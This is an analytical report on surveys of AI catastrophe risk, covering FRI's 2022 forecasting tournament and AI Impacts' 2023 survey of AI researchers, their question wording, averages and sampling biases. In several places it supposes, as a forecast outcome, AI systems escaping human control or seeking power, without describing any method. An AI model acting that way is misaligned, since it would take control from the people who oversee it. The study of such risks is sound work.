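# Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe probability, 2024 to 2026

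## How the risk is measured, and where the figures stood before 2024

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is the percentage chance someone gives that artificial intelligence will kill a large share of humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. There are no past cases from which to calculate this chance, so researchers ask people. They send questionnaires to AI scientists, recruit panels of experts and experienced forecasters, or pool estimates from anyone who signs up to a website, and publish one figure for the whole group.

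Public alarm about AI rose sharply in 2023. In May of that year hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It is not obvious that groups' estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe had been rising before then. AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, got a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome in both 2016 and 2022. In the three years after the statement, AI systems improved a great deal and many forecasters brought forward the date at which they expected human-level AI, so estimates might be expected to have risen. However, many of the figures that people present as a trend are answers to different questions.

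### Four outcomes that headlines merge

The narrowest outcome is extinction, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that runs forecasting studies, defines as AI reducing the world's population below 5,000. FRI defines "catastrophe" more broadly, as the loss of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The rest of this report uses the word in that sense. Ten percent of today's population is about 800 million people, roughly ten times the number killed in the Second World War.

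AI Impacts has asked about extinction together with disempowerment, by which it means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Its surveys also contain the "extremely bad" question, which asks respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The questionnaire gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad effect, so respondents can also include outcomes such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship.

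Extinction by 2100 would almost certainly involve a catastrophe by 2100, so a consistent forecaster gives catastrophe the higher probability. Extinction also cannot be more likely than "extinction or disempowerment". But either catastrophe or disempowerment could be the more likely of the two, because each can happen without the other. AI systems might take control of the world and leave everyone alive, or a terrorist might use AI to kill a billion people while governments stay in place. If one survey finds 5% for catastrophe and another finds 5% for disempowerment, the match is a coincidence.

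### Horizons, conditions, medians and means

A forecast needs a horizon, the date by which the event must happen. A fixed date gets closer as the years pass, which matters much more for 2030 than for 2100. A question about 2030 covered about eight years in 2022 and covers about four in late 2026. If the risk per year had stayed constant, the correct probability would have fallen by about half.

Some forecasts are also conditional: the respondent must assume that something else happens. Let C stand for catastrophe by 2100 and H for human-level AI by 2070. The ordinary, unconditional forecast then breaks up like this:

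P(C) = P(C if H) × P(H) + P(C if no H) × P(no H)

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening, that catastrophe is 10% likely if it happens, and that there is no danger otherwise. Her unconditional forecast of catastrophe is 5% and her conditional forecast is 10%. A reader who saw the 5% in one year's survey and the 10% in the next would see the forecast double, although she had not changed her mind. AI Impacts' "extremely bad" question is conditional. Respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. The question sets no time limit.

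A survey's headline figure also depends on which average it uses. If ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%, the median, which is the midpoint of the answers in order of size, is 5%. The mean, their sum divided by ten, is 16.4%. If the person at 80% changes their answer to 20%, the mean falls to 10.4% and the median stays at 5%. One worried respondent more or less can therefore move the mean enough to look like a wider change in opinion.

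The median can also mislead. People like round numbers, so answers cluster at 1, 5 and 10%, and the median can stay at one of these values for years while opinion shifts. It can also jump when only a few people change their answers. If the two people at 5% both move to 10%, the median doubles to 10% while the mean rises only from 16.4% to 17.4%. Both averages are worth checking where available, and comparing a mean from one year with a median from another is always a mistake.

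### The tournament of 2022

The fullest set of figures from before 2024 comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI held from June to October 2022. Its forecasters made their last revisions on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the alarm about AI in 2023 did not influence their answers. Before the XPT, people who wanted a number often quoted individuals, especially the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in his book *The Precipice* a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the coming century.

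FRI brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions such as who will win a foreign election. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate, from universities, companies and think tanks. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described how it worked to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Each person first made private forecasts. Superforecasters and experts then discussed and revised their forecasts in separate teams. FRI then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the last round everyone saw what other teams had forecast. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted on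 whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI's staff, gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
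| AI extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe was between five and six times as high. In percentage points, however, the gap was larger for catastrophe (almost ten points) than for extinction (under three). Both groups placed most of the risk late in the century. The superforecasters placed less than a tenth of the extinction risk to 2100 before 2050.

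The choice of outcome can change which danger ranks first. Superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), yet they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Figures for all causes combined are easy to mistake for the AI figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median expert estimates of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction from any source by 2100, and median superforecaster estimates of 9% and 1%. Speaking from memory in the interview, Karger gave 6% and 1% as the figures for AI.

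The two groups disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what it would do. Experts expected an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. But experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only 2 to 3%. Those who doubted that AI would cause extinction made written arguments that were compatible with very capable AI arriving soon. The skeptics stressed the practical difficulty of killing everyone, including people in very remote places whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down, and the likelihood that governments would regulate dangerous systems. Those who were more worried replied that AI might improve itself quickly and that people would hand it control of important systems because it was efficient.

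After the tournament, FRI sent participants a further survey with conditional questions. The 78 superforecasters who replied had given a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100. When FRI told them to assume artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, their median rose to 1%, and to 3% for extinction by 2200. The corresponding medians for the AI experts who replied were 2%, 6% and 7%. Assuming no danger in a world without AGI, the formula above gives an implied chance of AGI by 2070 of only about 22% for the superforecasters. That is odd, because their median date for advanced AI was 2060. Part of the explanation must be the definitions, since AGI in the later survey meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation. Another part may be that medians from separate questions need not be consistent with each other, as one person's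 answers should be.

### How far the debate moved anyone

FRI hoped that argument would bring the groups together, but it mostly didn't. In the private first round, AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, their forecasts were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had roughly halved, but the experts' figure was still several times higher. Karger puts little weight on the narrowing. He told Rodriguez and Harris that news during those months may have caused it, and that the test showing it to be statistically significant treats the forecasts as independent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither group materially influenced the other.

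Dropout makes it even harder to measure how opinion changed during the tournament. A reader commenting on FRI's announcement pointed out that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, and suggested that the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Karger accepts that this is a big problem for measuring the change, but he is less worried about the final figures because those who stayed changed their minds so little.

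The experts were a convenience sample. FRI wrote to laboratories and think tanks and asked its own contacts to spread the word, about 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them had real expertise. About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That probably raised the experts' figure. But Karger thinks the most alarmed specialists may have been too busy to take part, which would have lowered it. Three superforecasters also told him they were declining because they found the risks too far-fetched to be worth their time, which would leave those who took part slightly more worried than superforecasters in general. The experts' 3% is based on 29 responses and is a fair record of what this group believed, but much weaker evidence about AI researchers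 in general.

### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasting tournaments normally pay for accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event occurs, a person who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and a person who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. FRI set aside money to reward accuracy in a similar way on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030.

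The method breaks down for questions about 2100, because few people would change their answer for ten dollars payable in 78 years, and nobody could be paid after an extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) named slow feedback on accuracy as one reason ordinary tournaments suit this field badly. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a substitute in *Reciprocal Scoring*, which was to pay forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into two independent teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the error.

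The 2021 paper uses a small game to explain why this should draw out honest work rather than a lazy consensus. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three agree. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because a player who alone changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one player always does the modelling, the only stable answer is 500 million.

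The argument rests on an assumption, stated openly in the paper, that everyone who works hard expects the others who work hard to reach the same answer. That may be close enough to true for pandemic deaths in the near future. It looks doubtful for AI extinction, since two capable groups were still about eightfold apart after months of discussion. Also, if a forecaster believes the other team is biased, the way to win is to predict the bias. The paper's remedy is to use people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased, but no one has a record on questions about 2100.

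Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions that had answers within months. They divided about 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group gave its opinions without payment, another earned money for accuracy, and the third, using reciprocal scoring, earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. So reciprocal scoring can substitute for scoring against real outcomes over months, but it is still unknown whether it can do so over eighty years.

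In the XPT, each participant gave a personal forecast for the long-range questions and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. FRI paid for the predictions of the two groups' answers but paid nothing directly for the personal forecasts, which are the figures in the table. Hadshar lists incentives for accuracy among the differences between the tournament and expert surveys, but on the AI questions that advantage is smaller than the description suggests.

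One suggestive result of the payments was that people who predicted others well tended to give lower risks. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth of reciprocal scores, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth of their group, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting the world, the low numbers deserve more weight. But five experts is a very small sample, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned their better scores by predicting other superforecasters, a small circle who have discussed forecasts with one another for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Short-range accuracy has not settled the matter so far either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,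 which covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Comparing like with like

From here on, a change in a group's figure counts as a trend only if the question, population and time horizon are the same at both dates. If any of these differs, the comparison may still be worth making, but the difference has to be stated with it.

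Surveys must collect answers in the same way, as well as ask the same question, for their results to be comparable. FRI also put the XPT's questions to several hundred members of the public, recruited through the survey website Prolific. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts'. FRI then asked the same people again after showing them the known odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. Their median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When FRI later removed the smallest odds from the list, several people chose whichever number was now the lowest. They may have meant only that the risk seemed very small, with no particular number in mind. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. The effect on them is probably weaker, because both groups are more used to thinking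 about such probabilities, but how much weaker is unknown. A change of answer format between two surveys could therefore affect the results more than any real change of opinion.

Most of the older figures are not directly comparable with one another. Hadshar lists several alongside the XPT's results. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 conference survey gave 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100, and Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, stood at 1.9% for the same date. These two figures and the XPT's 3% and 0.38% share a horizon but come from four different populations, so the drop from 5% in 2008 to the experts' 3% in 2022 does not show that worry declined. Ord's 10% differs in more ways, since it is one man's judgment, runs to 2120 and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including kinds that leave people alive.

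Readers had the same problem comparing the XPT results with the much higher forecasts from Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with an excellent record. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one commenter agreed that the gap was wide enough to suggest a real disagreement. But the two groups did not seem to have answered the same question, and he expected the size of the disagreement to be hard to work out.

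## The survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in January 2024

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) comes closer than most surveys to asking the same population the same questions about AI risk over several years. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical wording each time. The 2023 wave is the latest with published results. Grace, Stewart and colleagues reported them in a January 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, with the same risk figures and more detail about who took part.

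Respondents answered in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release and five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The previous wave ran from June to August 2022. If events in between made AI researchers more worried about extinction, comparing the two waves should show it.

### How AI Impacts ran the survey

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 1,607 of the messages bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 researchers, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

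The organisers tried to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers also tested payment by offering $50 to one group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent gift to charity. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes. AI Impacts also sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. Payment and reminders help bring in people who have no particular interest in the subject.

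AI Impacts wanted to cover many topics in 15 minutes, so it put most questions to only a random fraction of respondents. It also wrote several versions of some questions and gave each person one at random. The groups that saw different versions should therefore have held the same opinions on average, and any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

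### The four risk questions

Every respondent received a question about how likely each of five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be, assuming HLMI will exist. On average, respondents put 52% on the two good outcomes and 27% on the two bad ones, including 9% on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About two-thirds thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one.

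Near the end of the survey, each person got one of three questions about extinction. The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added "within the next 100 years" to the general one. None of the three was conditional on HLMI.

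| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The mean for the loss-of-control version was 3.2 points higher than for the general version. It should have been the lowest of the three, or at least no higher than the general version's, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists or governments could also cause it with AI systems that followed their instructions. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the standard deviations Grace and colleagues published, is about 1.2 points, so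 the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in who got which question. More likely, naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more probable than the event it contains when that event is described on its own.

The medians make this effect look larger than it was. Many respondents answered exactly 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when more than half of all respondents answer 10% or more. That share was 47% for the general version and 51% for the loss-of-control version, so a difference of about four percentage points doubled the median.

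The mean estimate was 14.4% when the question covered only the next 100 years and 16.2% when it had no time limit. This suggests that respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century, but different people answered the two versions, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Why the means were 9% and 16%

Almost everyone in the sample answered both kinds of question, so the gap between 9% and 16.2% cannot come from surveying more worried people the second time. The definitions don't explain the gap either, because the "extremely bad" question covers more kinds of outcome and assumes that HLMI will arrive. Both differences should generally make its probability higher than that of the general extinction question, but it was lower.

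The answer format is the most likely reason that the mean was higher on the extinction questions than on the five-way question. A respondent who puts 50% on an extremely bad outcome in the five-way question has only 50% left for the four other outcomes on the same screen, two of them good. The extinction questions have a single blank, so someone who has no idea may write 50% to express uncertainty. A few such answers are enough to pull up the mean. The standard deviation on the general extinction question was 23 points, larger than the mean, so some answers were far above it. On the five-way question, only one respondent in ten gave 25% or more to an extremely bad outcome.

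Anyone quoting the survey could accurately say that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, 9% or 16%, because all three figures come from the same people's answers in the same 15 minutes.

### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Three of the four questions also appeared in the 2022 survey, and none of their medians moved. The "extremely bad" median was 5% in both years, the general extinction median was 5% in both, and the loss-of-control median was 10% in both. The means behaved less uniformly:

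| Question | Answers in 2022 | Mean in 2022 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 559 | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, general | 149 | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | 162 | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The two extinction questions show no detectable change, but the 2022 samples were too small to detect a modest one. For the general version, the standard error of the difference between the years is

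√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.9 points

where 22.1 and 23 are the standard deviations. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. The loss-of-control version allows a slightly wider range.

The fall from 14% to 9% is too large to dismiss in that way. The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, a drop of more than four times the standard error. The median didn't reflect this change because it was 5% in both years. In 2022 it would have risen to 10% if about two percentage points more of the respondents had answered 10% or higher, while a year later that would have taken about 12 points.

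It is harder to know whether researchers had become less worried. Grace and colleagues note that the average probability of extremely good outcomes also fell, so answers moved towards the middle and not simply towards optimism. Two changes in the survey may also have contributed. One is that the share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. If those who left early in 2022 were less worried than those who stayed, that year's mean was too high. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even if all 179 respondents who gave no usable answer to the question in 2022 had written 0%, the mean would have been about 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean of 9%.

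The other change was to the order of the questions. In 2023 half of the respondents rated eleven AI-related worries, such as misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, before they saw any mention of extinction. People who have just expressed concern about deepfakes may feel less need to express it again by giving a high probability to "extremely bad" outcomes. Comparing the two halves of the 2023 sample would test this directly, and AI Impacts has put the anonymised data online.

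Only the "extremely bad" question goes back to 2016, when its median was also 5%. Grace and colleagues mention another survey that belongs in the series, run in 2019 by Zhang and colleagues rather than AI Impacts. It offered the same five outcomes to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. 524 took part, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Including this survey makes the medians 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%, which is less steady than AI Impacts' results alone. The dip may reflect a real change in researchers' views or a difference in how the two teams recruited participants.

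### Earlier dates for human-level AI

The median risk estimates stayed the same from 2022 to 2023, but the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
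| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by averaging respondents' probability curves, although people often describe it as the median researcher's forecast. Each respondent supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, and the others received the years and filled in the probabilities. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. People who filled in years expected HLMI much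 sooner (17 years away) than those who filled in probabilities (34 years away). The combined figure of 24 years therefore depends partly on the decision to give the two formats equal weight. AI Impacts (2024) later published a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The accompanying announcement, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, pointed readers to open-source code for trying other methods.

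The evidence that the forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 is stronger than the evidence for the date itself. Even the 2023 question format that produced the later date gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The change was also statistically significant among respondents who filled in years. The four venues added in 2023 do not seem to have caused it, since expected dates differed by about three months between respondents who had published at the original two venues and those who had not.

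It is unclear how much respondents' worry depended on these dates. The "extremely bad" question assumes HLMI will exist, so a researcher who comes to expect it 13 years sooner could still give the same answer. The 100-year question depends more directly on timing, but it was first asked in 2023, so there is no earlier result to compare. Other attitudes changed over the longer period. The median probability of an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, and the share of researchers who thought society should give AI safety research higher priority rose from about half to more than two-thirds. Both changes happened mostly before the shift in HLMI dates.

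### Who did not answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Critics say the survey exaggerates the risk. A common argument is that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

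Grace convincingly rebuts the idea that skeptics quit the survey when they saw the extinction questions. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace also works through a worst case in which the 5% who left early, and another 5% who skipped the extinction question, were the least worried people in the sample. The full group's median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%.

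A bigger problem is that 85% of the researchers invited did not respond. AI Impacts notes that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%. These comparisons show that the organisers did a competent job, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

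Of the researchers contacted, 15% answered the survey, and 57.8% of those respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents shared that view, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%. That would require a difference of about nine percentage points between the two groups, which is not huge, and the survey cannot rule it out.

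Several pieces of evidence count against the idea that non-response bias inflated the survey's risk estimates. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond than average. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median of 10%, twice the figure for Europe and North America, so a better regional balance would probably raise the result. Women also responded less often and gave fewer extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents.

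The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Those who chose "a little" or "very little" had discussed the subject a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey to express alarm. Their answers are the most useful check on whether alarmed researchers skewed the results. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal".

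The journal article also has a table showing a much wider gap, which cannot be right as printed. In that table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the issue gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%. Their median answer would then have to be above 10%, but the next table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more about the issue. The 9% and 5% medians are therefore the safer evidence.

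A self-selected audience gave much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard and answered an adapted version of the general extinction question before it began. Their median was in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the wording and answer format differed slightly and more than two years had passed. But if people like these had dominated ESPAI, its median would very likely have been higher than 5%.

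The sample could also be biased in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. People who expect little from AI presumably publish less AI research. This selection might make the HLMI dates too early, but it could push the risk answers up or down.

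Critics sometimes also point to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both supporters of work on AI risk. Grace replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance and kept question wordings from 2016, which probably matters more because both steps limit how far anyone could steer the result.

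### What respondents meant by 5%

Some critics suspect that people write 5% when they mean "very unlikely". The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament gives this some support, because the public's estimates there fell about 600,000-fold after people saw the odds of some rare events. AI Impacts answers that someone whose real belief was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Nearly half of the sample also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe they all meant a tiny fraction of a percent. If thinking about rare events lowered estimates, researchers who had considered the subject at length should have given lower numbers than the others, but theirs were somewhat higher.

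This is a good reply to the claim that researchers really believe the risk is negligible. It is a weaker reply to the milder claim that 5% is a habitual answer for anything unlikely but worth worrying about, and that the same person might have written 2% or 8% on another day. On the "extremely bad" question, a fifth of all respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and the median is in that group. It would reach 10% only if the share answering 10% or more rose from 38% to half, and it would fall below 5% only if about 8% of the sample switched from 5% or more to a lower answer. The stability of the median since 2016 is therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same. The share answering 10% or more is a better measure of change, and it fell on the one question with a large enough sample to show a fall.

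Another objection is that respondents estimated the probability of extinction without any account of how it would happen. The extinction questions describe no sequence of events, and even the loss-of-control version names only a general cause. Grace accepts part of this criticism, and lists among the survey's main weaknesses that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, and in her experience AI researchers tend to be more concerned about those. She defends the combined wording by arguing that a permanent loss of control would in effect end humanity too. That choice is reasonable for a researcher, but it means headlines about AI "wiping out" humanity overstated what the respondents had said.

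Respondents' other answers give some idea of what they had in mind. They gave at least even odds to ten of eleven traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043. The exception was taking actions to attain power, which is central to the best-known argument that AI could cause extinction. But 73% thought the risk of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents also read a short argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a very capable machine may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. However, in a separate group asked why people worry about future risks from AI, 55% attributed the concern largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

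These answers are consistent with respondents who take several kinds of danger seriously but don't agree on how extinction would happen. The 5% should not be read as the result of thousands of experts working through a mechanism and estimating each step. A person can still have reasonable grounds for a probability without a detailed mechanism, just as someone can expect a risky construction project to go wrong without knowing which part will fail.

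### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. The clearest evidence of this limit is that respondents gave very different dates for two nearly identical events. HLMI concerns every *task*, while "full automation of labour" means machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023 they were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart, and the gap was even larger in 2016 and 2022.

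The two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time. These differences can explain some of the gap, but they would not shift a group's forecast by seven decades if its members had firm beliefs about when machines will outperform people. A more basic problem is that 206 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a higher chance that AI would master some skill within ten years than within twenty. AI Impacts removed those answers.

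This criticism applies only partly to the risk questions. Their answers varied far less with wording. The means for the three versions of the extinction question were between 14.4% and 19.4%, and almost nobody could have misread them the way people may have misread "full automation". Agreement between similar wordings shows that the survey measured stable opinions, but it is not evidence that those opinions are accurate, because hundreds of people who shared a mistaken assumption would also agree.

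Grace is more modest about the survey. In the FAQ, she describes the forecasts as rough guesses and argues that they are useful mainly because people used to assume that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction. The survey shows that some of them are, which removes a good reason for the public to relax. Whether the true median is 3% or 8% makes little difference to that finding, but it does matter for identifying trends, and ESPAI is much less reliable for that.

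### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results. On 28 July 2025, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum for surveys newer than the 2023 wave, and Grace replied on 30 July that the 2024 results "should be out soon". As of June 2026 the FAQ still listed them as "coming soon". In May 2026 traders on Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a play-money market on those results, gave a 69% chance that the "extremely bad" median would rise above 5%.

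AI Impacts gave people who declined the 2024 survey a link where they could explain why. Tens of thousands of invitations went out, and 12 people used the link. Two of them declined because they wanted to prevent effects they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a shift of attention from present-day problems to distant ones. Twelve replies are far too few to measure bias, but they show that some researchers decline because of their opinions.

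Because of the delay, no published results from the largest survey of AI researchers' views on extinction cover opinion after October 2023. When the 2024 results appear, they should allow the first comparison between two large samples, and may include the first repeat of the question about the next 100 years.

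## Forecasting Research Institute studies of 2024 and 2025

The XPT ended with AI experts and superforecasters still about eightfold apart on the probability of extinction by 2100. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time for even a clever person to absorb them. Others suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. FRI ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 to test these explanations, and published the results in March 2024.

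### Eight weeks of argument

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, explains how they chose the 22 participants. The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had impressed FRI or their fellow forecasters with their reasoning. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected each of them to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested the first candidates, and FRI then searched more widely.

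FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so neither group's figure estimates what any larger population believes. The project can only show whether the gap between the groups changed.

FRI asked whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. It defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much closer to extinction than to the 10% death toll in FRI's usual definition of catastrophe. The answer would be no if AI killed half of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, or if AI took control of a world that stayed populous and rich.

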